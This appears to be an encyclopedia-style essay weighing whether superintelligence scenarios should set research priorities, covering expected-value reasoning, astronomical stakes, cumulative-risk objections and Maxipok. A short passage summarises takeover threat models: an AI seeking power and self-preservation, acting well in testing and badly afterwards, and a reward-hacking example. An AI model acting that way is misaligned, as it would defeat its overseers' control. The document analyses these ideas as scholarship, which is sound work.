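# Should Superintelligence Scenarios Set Research Priorities? The Arguments, and the Case for Suspending Judgement

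## The dispute and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have written about what might happen if someone built one, and some think it could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. Some of them also argue that research on preventing this should take priority over other research, even if the scenario is improbable, because so much is at stake. Some opponents think the scenario is far-fetched, others take it seriously but reject the argument for giving this research priority, and others think nobody is in a position to judge the scenario.

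### Origins

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design better machines than humans can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Even so, his abstract begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom later made the subject a question of priorities. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined the term and estimated when such a system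 might arrive. A few years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called superintelligence "the most important invention ever made". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) covered the paths to such a system, its dangers and the strategies for dealing with them, the three parts that Brundage (2015) identifies in a review. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, credit the book with a huge influence on elite opinion.

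On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble gave the aim as opening up discussion. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General was citing the statement in support of global AI governance. By late 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was writing that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent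 Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, which also quotes a member of Congress who wants a ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a global slowdown that September, as Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* recounts. American federal policy falls far short of a ban or a global slowdown. President Trump signed orders to limit state regulation of AI and chose a voluntary scheme in which developers let intelligence agencies screen their most capable models before release, according to *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) by the public-affairs broadcaster TVW.

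### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument for putting this research first runs as follows.

1. Humans may build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence may cause an existential catastrophe, that is, human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.
3. The loss would be enormous.
4. Research done now can lower the chance of such a catastrophe.
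5. Research priorities should follow expected value: the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.
6. So research on preventing a catastrophe from superintelligence should come first.

Premise 1 uses Bostrom's demanding definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because a single brain does many things better. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The definition leaves open what the system is made of and whether it is conscious.

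Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a three-step argument for expecting superintelligence. He expects humans to build human-level AI within centuries, and AI more intelligent than any human to follow within decades. That AI would be better than its makers at designing AI, so it would produce superintelligence within further decades. Each step holds only if there are no "defeaters", by which he means a disaster, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. He grants that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, argues from evolution that superintelligence is possible. Natural selection produced the human brain through a crude local search, and it would be odd if that search had found the best possible design. Timing is much harder to argue about. Fisher and Severini trace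 the disagreement over whether AI will transform society largely to beliefs about how technology develops over the long run, a subject on which AI engineers have no special authority.

Premise 2 needs a longer defence, because nothing in the definition of a superintelligence makes it dangerous. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, reconstruct the case around four questions:

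- Why would an AI system seek power? Resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals would tend to acquire the one and protect the other. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
- Why would it succeed? It might far outclass people at persuasion, weapons design or finance. Large numbers of copies might work together, and people might simply hand power over, as an army might with its drones.
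- Why would that be catastrophic? The system could compete with people for resources they depend on, or disable them to stop them from interfering.
- Why would anyone deploy it? Rival companies and governments press one another to move fast, and a system might behave well in testing and badly afterwards.

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. If this is right, a system could be intelligent enough to do all this without being wise enough not to. Developers also do not simply choose a system's goals. Bales and colleagues describe a small example in which a system trained on a boat-racing video game was rewarded for points, and it steered in circles collecting them instead of winning the race.

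Critics have disputed most of this. Eric Drexler argues that developers can build advanced systems that have no goals in the relevant sense. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system with intelligence general enough to threaten humanity would also reflect on its goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues themselves advise reading the arguments as attempts to show that their conclusion is plausible, not to prove it. The scenario is also only one way AI might contribute to a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from accidents and from deliberate misuse, such as a small group using AI to make a pathogen, which would not require superintelligence. Evidence about one of these routes is not necessarily evidence about another.

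The size of the loss in premise 3 depends on what one counts. The death of everyone now alive would be an enormous loss on any ordinary view. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also counts the whole future, and concludes that on many theories of value even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. His definition of an existential risk covers more than extinction. It could also include a world in which people survive but AI systems have permanently shut them out of every important decision. Swoboda and colleagues find that writers on both sides switch between "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme", and they propose reserving "existential" mainly for extinction. Two people who give different probabilities for an "existential catastrophe" may have different events in mind.

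Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but a danger that nobody can affect gives no reason to fund research on it, however terrible it is. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom observed that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if it is substantially probable and if people's actions can significantly change that probability. Häggström, who thinks the danger is real, writes that no one has yet presented a convincing plan for AI alignment, the task of giving AI systems goals that match human values.

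### Credence and expected value

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In 2010 Chalmers had a credence of over one-half that human-level AI would exist before 2100. People in the field use p(doom) for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A p(doom) figure means little unless the person giving it specifies the outcome and period it covers.

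Premise 5 involves multiplying credences by values. Suppose a household's cellar has a 2 per cent chance of flooding in any year, and a flood would do €10,000 of damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × €10,000, or €200 a year. A valve that costs €90 a year would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent and the expected loss to €50. With the valve, the household's total expected cost is €50 + €90 = €140 a year, which is €60 less than without it.

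The decision to buy a valve depends on how much it lowers the chance, here by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth €150. The original 2 per cent chance is not enough to decide. Similarly, a 10 per cent credence in catastrophe does not establish whether a particular grant is worth making. That depends on the marginal probability, the probability that this one project makes the difference between catastrophe and survival, which may be very small even when the danger is large.

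Cutting the chance of losing €150 million by one in a million is also worth €150, so anyone who goes strictly by expected value in euros must rate it as highly as the valve. In the same way, premises 3 and 5 together imply that if the loss is large enough, almost any reduction in its probability will do.

The argument so far doesn't show that the valve should come first. The same €90 might do more good if spent on a smoke alarm. To reach the conclusion in line 6, a defender has to add that no other research offers a larger expected gain for the same money and effort, and defenders seldom make that comparison explicit. Many people who take the scenario seriously claim less. Chalmers wrote that if there is even a small chance of an intelligence explosion, "we would do well to think about" how to influence its outcome. The 2023 statement called for a global priority "alongside" others, gave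 no probability and did not mention superintelligence, so a person could sign it and still reject line 6.

### Known odds and unknown odds

The 2 per cent for the cellar could come from an insurer's records of similar houses. Nobody has records of superintelligences.

Two bags of a hundred balls illustrate the difference. One holds fifty red and fifty black balls, and the other holds red and black in an undisclosed mixture. Asked for the chance of drawing red, a person may well answer "one half" for both. That is the actual proportion of red balls in the first bag, but for the second it reflects only that the person has no reason to favour either colour, and a handful of draws could change the estimate substantially. Economists often use "risk" for known odds and "uncertainty" for unknown ones. "Existential risk" does not follow that usage, and Bostrom acknowledges in the 2013 paper that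 the probability of such risks is often difficult to assess.

Some philosophers would assign a single probability in both cases and calculate as before. Others think the honest response to unknown odds is an imprecise credence, a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. Suppose the household has no flood records and can say only that the valve would lower the yearly chance of a flood by between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. The valve is then worth between €10 and €300 a year. At a price of €90, the household can no longer use the calculation to decide whether to buy it.

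Not knowing the odds is different from knowing that they are low. Häggström makes this point about timing when he writes that it would be reckless to treat the uncertainties as an excuse for assuming that superhuman AI is decades away or impossible. The uncertainties don't justify assuming that it is close, either.

### Three questions that people run together

The dispute involves three questions: what to believe about the scenario, what research to fund or do, and what governments may impose on others. Answering one does not settle the rest. Belief depends on the evidence. Choosing research means comparing uses of money and time, and a donor can make that choice for herself. A law binds people who do not share the legislator's view of how likely the scenario is and who may lose income or useful products because of it, so it needs to be justified to them too.

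To suspend judgement on a claim is to consider it and neither believe nor disbelieve it. This settles only what to believe. A donor who suspends judgement on whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity can consistently fund experiments on whether current AI systems resist being switched off. A legislator who also suspends judgement can consistently vote for a duty to report accidents and against a ban on development.

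The questions are also separate for people with firm views. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by long-standing critics of environmental alarm, attacks precise-looking estimates of catastrophe but still calls on developers and governments to account for real risks from AI. Häggström reports a growing feeling among AI safety researchers that alignment research is no longer enough and that slowing AI development may be necessary. For someone who shares that feeling, a stronger belief in the danger may be a reason to shift effort from research to legislation.

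### The main positions

- Those who argue from astronomical stakes, Bostrom above all, hold that the future is so valuable that even a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs other goods.
- Those who argue from substantial risk think a catastrophe probable enough to demand action on ordinary grounds, without counting the far future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), puts the chance of an AI takeover near that of a coin flip if developers build as fast and as easily as they can.
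- Opponents of fanaticism, the view that a tiny enough chance of a great enough good is better than any certain modest good, reject premise 5 where the probabilities become minute.
- Sceptics about the scenario deny premise 1 or premise 2, or think them very unlikely to hold together; Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the takeover risk overblown and, in a remark that TVW quotes, calls capture and centralised control of AI the biggest danger.
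- Advocates of suspending judgement think the claims too poorly grounded to believe or deny, and some of them also decline to give a precise credence.
- Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does, a complaint about the effects of the debate that could be correct even if every premise were true.

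## The argument from astronomical stakes

The argument from astronomical stakes puts a number on premise 3, the size of the loss, and that number then does most of the work. The formula is:

expected gain = reduction in the probability of catastrophe × value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy

A defender therefore has to show only that the future is vast and that some research would improve its chances at least slightly, not that a superintelligence will probably destroy humanity.

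The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the intuition behind the formula in 1984, in a passage that Bostrom quotes. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Survivors of the first war could have descendants throughout that time.

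### Bostrom's calculations

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, first counted what humanity loses by settling space late. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, to hold about 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros). A planet-sized computer might draw enough energy from one star to do 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain does perhaps 10¹⁷. So the supercluster could support

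10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at a time, and a century's delay costs about 10³⁸ lives. For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, he also tried ten billion biological people per star. That still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed, though the argument so far seems to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would lose only a tiny share of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years. He therefore estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, and says that reducing this risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

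The conclusion assumes that value adds up across people and that creating a happy person counts as a gain. Bostrom also considers someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster comparable with poverty or disease. The stakes rise again if she thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that some living people will survive long enough to share in the settlement of space. But those people would need advanced technology before they died of old age, so she has a reason to speed up its development that the ordinary utilitarian lacks.

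In the 2013 paper Bostrom starts with a much smaller future. Suppose a billion people can live on Earth sustainably for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. He then considers cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, or one chance in a hundred million:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

The result is a hundred million lives, a hundred times the value of a million lives, as he states.

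His second calculation uses a future of simulated minds, with room for 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. The cut in risk is now one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. Bostrom values it at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. His own inputs give a different answer:

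10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

The printed figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. Contributors to an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, found the same discrepancy. Correcting the error strengthens Bostrom's conclusion, but it is uncomfortable that such a large error can make no difference to what the calculation recommends.

Bostrom derives from these figures a rule he calls Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and he grants that there are other moral ends. He also acknowledges in a note that extremely small chances and infinite values raise problems he has not solved. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because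 some risk of extinction always remains, extinction is the worst case whatever people do, so maximin would favour enjoying the present.

Bostrom suggests that the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk may be to fund analysis of many such risks and of possible countermeasures. He worries that new funding would go to minor risks that researchers in established disciplines already know how to study, and not to machine superintelligence and other subjects that fit no standard method. On this view, the difficulty of studying superintelligence does not justify studying something else instead.

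### Strong longtermism and the price of a life

Bostrom's figures show that a small cut in risk would be valuable, but not whether anyone can buy one or what it would cost. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) try to address this in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future, from roughly a century on. More precisely, they claim that in the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend money that can go to any cause, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future.

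An obvious doubt is that the effects of anything done today will fade. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some states of the world are persistent, meaning that the world would stay in them for an extremely long time once it reached them. Extinction is one. They argue that a world in which a superintelligence holds power is another, because the superintelligence could copy itself and would not age. If an action now changes the chance of ending up in a better persistent state, its expected effects will not fade.

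They use insecticide-treated bednets as the benchmark. Nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. Their main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴, their low estimate is 10¹⁸ and their restricted estimate is 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate assumes no space settlement and no conscious machines, only ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years.

For AI, they assume a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending on safety research and policy would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. That spending would therefore reduce the risk by 0.1 per cent × 1 per cent, or 10⁻⁵, which works out to 10⁻¹² for each $100. Multiplying by 10¹⁴ future lives gives the equivalent of 100 lives saved per $100. The table includes their figures for other risks for comparison.

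| Equivalent lives saved per $100 | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only AI beats bednets in all three columns. On the restricted estimate it beats them by a factor of 4,000, while pandemic work falls slightly short and asteroid detection far short. So anyone who wants the conclusion without counting on space colonies or digital minds has to rely on the AI figures, which have the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They report expert judgements that mostly put the probability of existential catastrophe from superintelligence between 1 and 10 per cent, and they use 0.1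 per cent to be cautious. The claim that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred is their own estimate, and they cite no survey for it.

They ask how low the estimates would have to be for the argument to fail. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that risk, then on the restricted estimate $100 would save 0.001 lives, and spending it on bednets would save more. They find this combination unreasonable, but accept that others will disagree.

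Even if the comparison is sound, it doesn't establish line 6 of the argument, because distributing bednets is not research. Greaves and MacAskill do extend the reasoning to careers, using the example of a graduate, Adam, who can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. They think AI safety is the better choice in expectation. They also point out that if nobody yet knows a good way to help the far future, society could fund research to look for one, or save the money until one appears. Anyone who objects that we can't influence the far future has to rule out these options too.

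The argument is about how to spend one more dollar at a time when few people were funding such work. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill could name only one major foundation with a key focus on the risks of superintelligence, and it spent under $30 million a year on them. They are not sure their thesis would still hold if the world already devoted a tenth of its income to the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, note that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive form is plausible.

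The stakes of AI could be astronomical even for someone who sees no loss in happy people never being born, and who can therefore deny that extinction is astronomically bad. A superintelligence that took power might settle the stars with a huge workforce of artificial minds, or serve a dictator who wanted many human followers. If those beings matter morally, safety research would affect how well an enormous population lives, which most theories of population ethics count as important. Even a pessimist who expects the future to be worse than nothing has a reason to make it less bad.

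The argument is much less robust to discounting, the practice of giving later benefits less weight just because they are later. Bostrom thought in 2003 that his conclusion would survive some discounting. Greaves and MacAskill think even a modest rate would defeat theirs, and the arithmetic supports them, because at 1 per cent a year an endless succession of equally good years is worth only about a hundred years at full value. They report that moral philosophers almost unanimously reject this kind of discounting, while 38 per cent of the specialist economists in one survey did.

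### When a low estimate may be wrong

A sceptic might reply that 0.1 per cent is far too high, and that the real chance of an AI catastrophe is more like one in a billion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in "Probing the Improbable" (2010) why nobody should take such a figure at face value. Any estimate comes from an analysis, and the analysis may be flawed. The total probability therefore has two parts:

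P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose the sceptic's analysis puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that it contains a serious mistake. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a mistake then adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ to the total risk, a hundred times the sceptic's estimate. An error could also mean that the risk is lower than one in a billion, but that would hardly change the total. Bostrom takes up the argument in the 2013 paper and adds that most of the risk may lie in the possibility that the scientific assessment is wrong.

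How much this adds depends on the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed, which the formula does not determine. An error in a safety report on a new toaster is no reason to fear for humanity. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe is harder to dismiss for a machine more intelligent than its makers, but anyone who uses that figure still has to argue for it.

Model error also raises the probability of the danger but not the marginal probability. If the reasoning behind a grant is flawed, the grant may achieve nothing or make matters worse, for example by helping a company build dangerous systems sooner. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to treat success as no more likely than harm. That is reasonable for research in general, but it gives little indication of how large the benefit is.

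### What one safer century is worth

The argument so far assumes that the future has a fixed value, which humanity secures by avoiding catastrophe. But reaching Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives would require avoiding catastrophe for ten million centuries in a row. For even a 50 per cent chance of that, the risk per century would have to be about one in fourteen million. Bostrom describes 10 to 20 per cent as a fairly typical estimate for this century alone.

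In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad begins with this issue of cumulative risk, using Bostrom's hundred-million-lives calculation as his example. That calculation makes sense if the 10⁻⁸ reduction applies to the total risk over all time. But a research project today mainly affects the risk in the coming decades, and humanity will face other dangers after that.

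In "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023), Thorstad works out how much this matters. Suppose each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is the value of this century times the chance of surviving it, plus the value of the next century times the chance of surviving both, and so on:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

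If humanity does survive this century, it has v from this century and can expect v(1 − r)/r from the rest, which adds up to v/r. Now let some project reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century goes up by f × r, so:

gain = (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Because r cancels out, the gain from removing a given fraction of this century's risk is the same whether the risk is high or low. With a risk of 20 per cent per century, surviving this century is worth 5v. A project that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it from 20 to 18 per cent and gains 0.02 × 5v, or 0.1v. With a risk of 1 per cent, surviving is worth 100v, and removing a tenth of the risk gains 0.001 × 100v, which is also 0.1v. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only v, the value of one century.

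The more dangerous later centuries are, the less we gain by reaching them. This is awkward for anyone who thinks both that the world is very dangerous and that saving it has astronomical value.

Bostrom's first calculation assumed a billion lives per century. At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, surviving this century is worth five billion lives, so reducing this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 50 lives instead of a hundred million.

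Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI hold up better. If there are ten billion lives a century, as in their restricted estimate, and the total risk is again a constant 20 per cent, surviving this century is worth fifty billion lives. They guess that $1 billion would cut the risk by 10⁻⁵, which saves the equivalent of 500,000 lives, or 0.05 per $100. AI safety still beats bednets, but by a factor of 2 instead of 4,000. If the constant risk is 1 per cent, the factor is 40. The research is therefore still a good buy on these figures after Thorstad's result, but the guess about what $1 billion can achieve now needs to be roughly right, whereas before it could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

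The model's obvious weak point is that it holds v constant, while the astronomical numbers come from a civilisation that expands. A civilisation spreading through space at a steady speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. Suppose the value of successive centuries grows in the same way, from v to 8v to 27v. Removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk then gains about 60v instead of 0.1v. This is six hundred times more but still far short of 10¹⁶ lives, because the chance of surviving so many dangerous centuries falls faster than the volume grows.

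### The time of perils

A better reply for defenders is to drop the assumption of constant risk. Perhaps humanity is in a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period that will end if humanity survives it. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000v, and cutting its risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, gains 200v, two thousand times as much as under constant risk.

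For this to work, the later risk has to be very low. If it falls only to 1 per cent per century, the gain is 2v. The perils also have to end soon. If the 20 per cent risk lasts for ten centuries before it drops to 0.01 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains about 27v. If it lasts for fifty centuries, the gain falls back to about 0.1v, because humanity will almost certainly not reach the safe period. The risk also has to stay low for thousands of centuries, even though people will presumably keep developing new technologies.

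Bostrom gives three reasons to expect safety once humanity reaches technological maturity, the point at which it can do nearly everything technology allows. A disaster on one planet could no longer kill everyone, because people would live on many. Few dangerous technologies would be left to discover. And the civilisation would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, so it could foresee dangers and plan for them.

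Superintelligence is an attractive candidate because it could protect against every kind of risk at once. Settlements on other planets would help against asteroids, but perhaps not against a hostile AI that can also travel between planets. Superintelligence could also arrive soon, and the calculation works only if the change comes soon. It might also bring about the other changes sooner by speeding up research and space travel.

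The argument uses superintelligence twice, as the danger that research should avert and as the source of the safety that makes survival so valuable. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because research on controlling a superintelligence can prevent a catastrophe only if someone can build one. If the research then succeeds, humanity has a powerful and cooperative system to protect it. The time of perils hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but falls later, is therefore easier to defend for research on AI than for asteroid detection, which could save a world that never gets such protection.

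But a defender still has to assume that the cooperative system could suppress wars, engineered plagues and rival AI systems, and that its goals would remain acceptable for a very long time. Research that makes the first superintelligence safe for its first few decades would not by itself establish either assumption. Someone who thinks we know too little to say how a superintelligence would behave should not assume that it would keep us safe for a million years.

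One may not need to be confident in the time of perils, however. Richard Yetter Chappell, a moral philosopher, builds on the point about model error in "Rule High Stakes In, Not Out" (2025). A model in which the stakes are low cannot rule out high stakes if the model itself may be wrong. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of Thorstad's constant risk of 20 per cent and gives 1 per cent to the version in which it drops to 0.01 per cent after this century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth

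0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 200v ≈ 2.1v

That is about 20 times the gain from constant risk alone, and nearly all of it comes from the hypothesis she thinks is 99 per cent likely to be false. Greaves and MacAskill recommend treating estimates of future population the same way. A 50 per cent chance of no future only halves the expected number of people, while a small chance of a huge population can multiply it.

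The calculation therefore limits what Thorstad's result can prove. The value of safety research falls to an ordinary level only if one is very confident that the danger will not end soon, and it is hard to see what could justify that confidence about the next few centuries. But the defender, who began with a large future that seemed to be there to lose, now relies on a small credence in an especially favourable one. Her case becomes more open to the charge of fanaticism as that credence shrinks.

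### Futures between very good and worthless

One can accept that the far future matters most and still reject Maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, denies that people who take the long view should make reducing existential risk their sole priority. It argues that the future could become somewhat better or worse without any catastrophe.

The paper splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. A plus sign marks what they become if one takes the action:

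gain = (P⁺ − P) × K + P⁺ × (K⁺ − K)

The first part is the value of the change in existential risk, and the second is the value of improving the futures in which humanity survives. Maxipok ignores the second part, which is harmless only if that part is small.

An example in the paper shows how Maxipok can go wrong. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone, and governments consider setting up a strong world government. This would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less varied, lowering the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all later times. Suppose that, without the world government, the future is worth 100 if humanity survives. The expected value is then 0.99 × 100 = 99. With the world government, survival is certain but the future is worth only 95. Following Maxipok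 would mean setting up the world government, even though the expected value is 4 lower.

Defenders of Maxipok could say that real choices are not like this, because likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy. If it is true, and nothing we do can produce a future in between, then all we can usefully do is make a very good future more likely. Bostrom himself says, in a passage that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value.

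One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover the best way to live and adopt it. The paper replies with the case of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. Another defence is that value has an upper limit, so a peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people is already close to the best possible. But badness seems to have no such limit, so bad futures would still differ greatly from one another.

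The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, in which case any future not devoted to them is close to worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on whether they are that much better, but argues that Dichotomy would not follow even if they were. Different groups might divide up space, and if a group that controls 30 per cent of all resources puts them to the best use, the future has about 30 per cent of its possible value. Someone who raises that share to 31 per cent has done an enormous amount of good without preventing an existential catastrophe.

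This requires that small changes last. The paper argues that they could, because artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. Star systems might also be so easy to defend that whoever first settles them keeps them. The paper considers such a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. A critic who thinks that only extinction has lasting effects would aim for the survival of human-originating civilisation rather than return to Maxipok. That aim would not support research on AI alignment, because a civilisation of machines that had replaced us would count as survival.

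This amendment keeps superintelligence near the top of the agenda but adds to the list of aims. Besides stopping an AI takeover, they include keeping any single country or company from controlling the first superintelligent systems, settling what rights digital minds should have, and postponing claims on other planets until people have had time to think. The paper calls an event a "grand challenge" if the decisions surrounding it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent.

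The criticism of Maxipok is convincing as far as it goes, though it applies less to Bostrom's 2013 version, a rule of thumb with admitted exceptions, than to the "one, two, three and four" of 2003. The alternative is hard to put into practice, because the 5 per cent in the example is stipulated and nobody knows how to measure whether a treaty has made all later civilisation 5 per cent worse or 2 per cent better. Thorstad's calculation also applies to the amendment. If every century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, the whole expected future is worth 4v, and a permanent 5 per cent improvement in it is worth 0.2v. The improvement, like survival, has astronomical value only if the future is long and safe.

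## The argument that the risk is too large to ignore

Many people who want research on superintelligence to come first argue that the risk to people now alive is substantial by the standards we apply to other dangers. This argument does not rely on the future being astronomically valuable.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, distinguishes this argument from Pascal's wager. The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that one should live as a believer because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Häggström concludes that the risk from superintelligence is nonzero, then adds a footnote because readers tend to take "nonzero" to mean "very small". He writes that he is "not in the business of making Pascal's Wager-type arguments". He puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next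 hundred years close to the 10 per cent that Toby Ord gave in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), claiming that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that developers can't choose what goals a trained system ends up with, and would have no second attempt with a superintelligence. Because the claim is conditional, the probability of catastrophe also depends on whether anyone builds such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree that nobody will. A reader who believes them has more reason to campaign for a halt than to fund alignment research.

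### Chappell's basic argument

The argument can start from a much lower number. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, addresses people who don't think AI safety is worth discussing at all, and asks them which of these premises they reject:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing rules it out in principle, and we should not expect politics or society to block it by default. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and should give at least a 1 per cent chance to its arriving within five years.
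2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, humans may gradually lose their power over events.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of human extinction or disempowerment. Such risks call for urgent investigation and for investment in precautions.

Chappell concludes that AI risk calls for both. He counts a risk as credible and near-term if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that within a decade we develop technology we can't be confident of surviving. That 1 per cent is the chance of building the technology, and the chance of extinction may be much lower. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 10 per cent chance that it would kill everyone if built, puts the chance of extinction by this route at only 0.1 per cent. By her estimates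 the risk still meets Chappell's threshold, because she can't be confident of surviving a technology that has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone.

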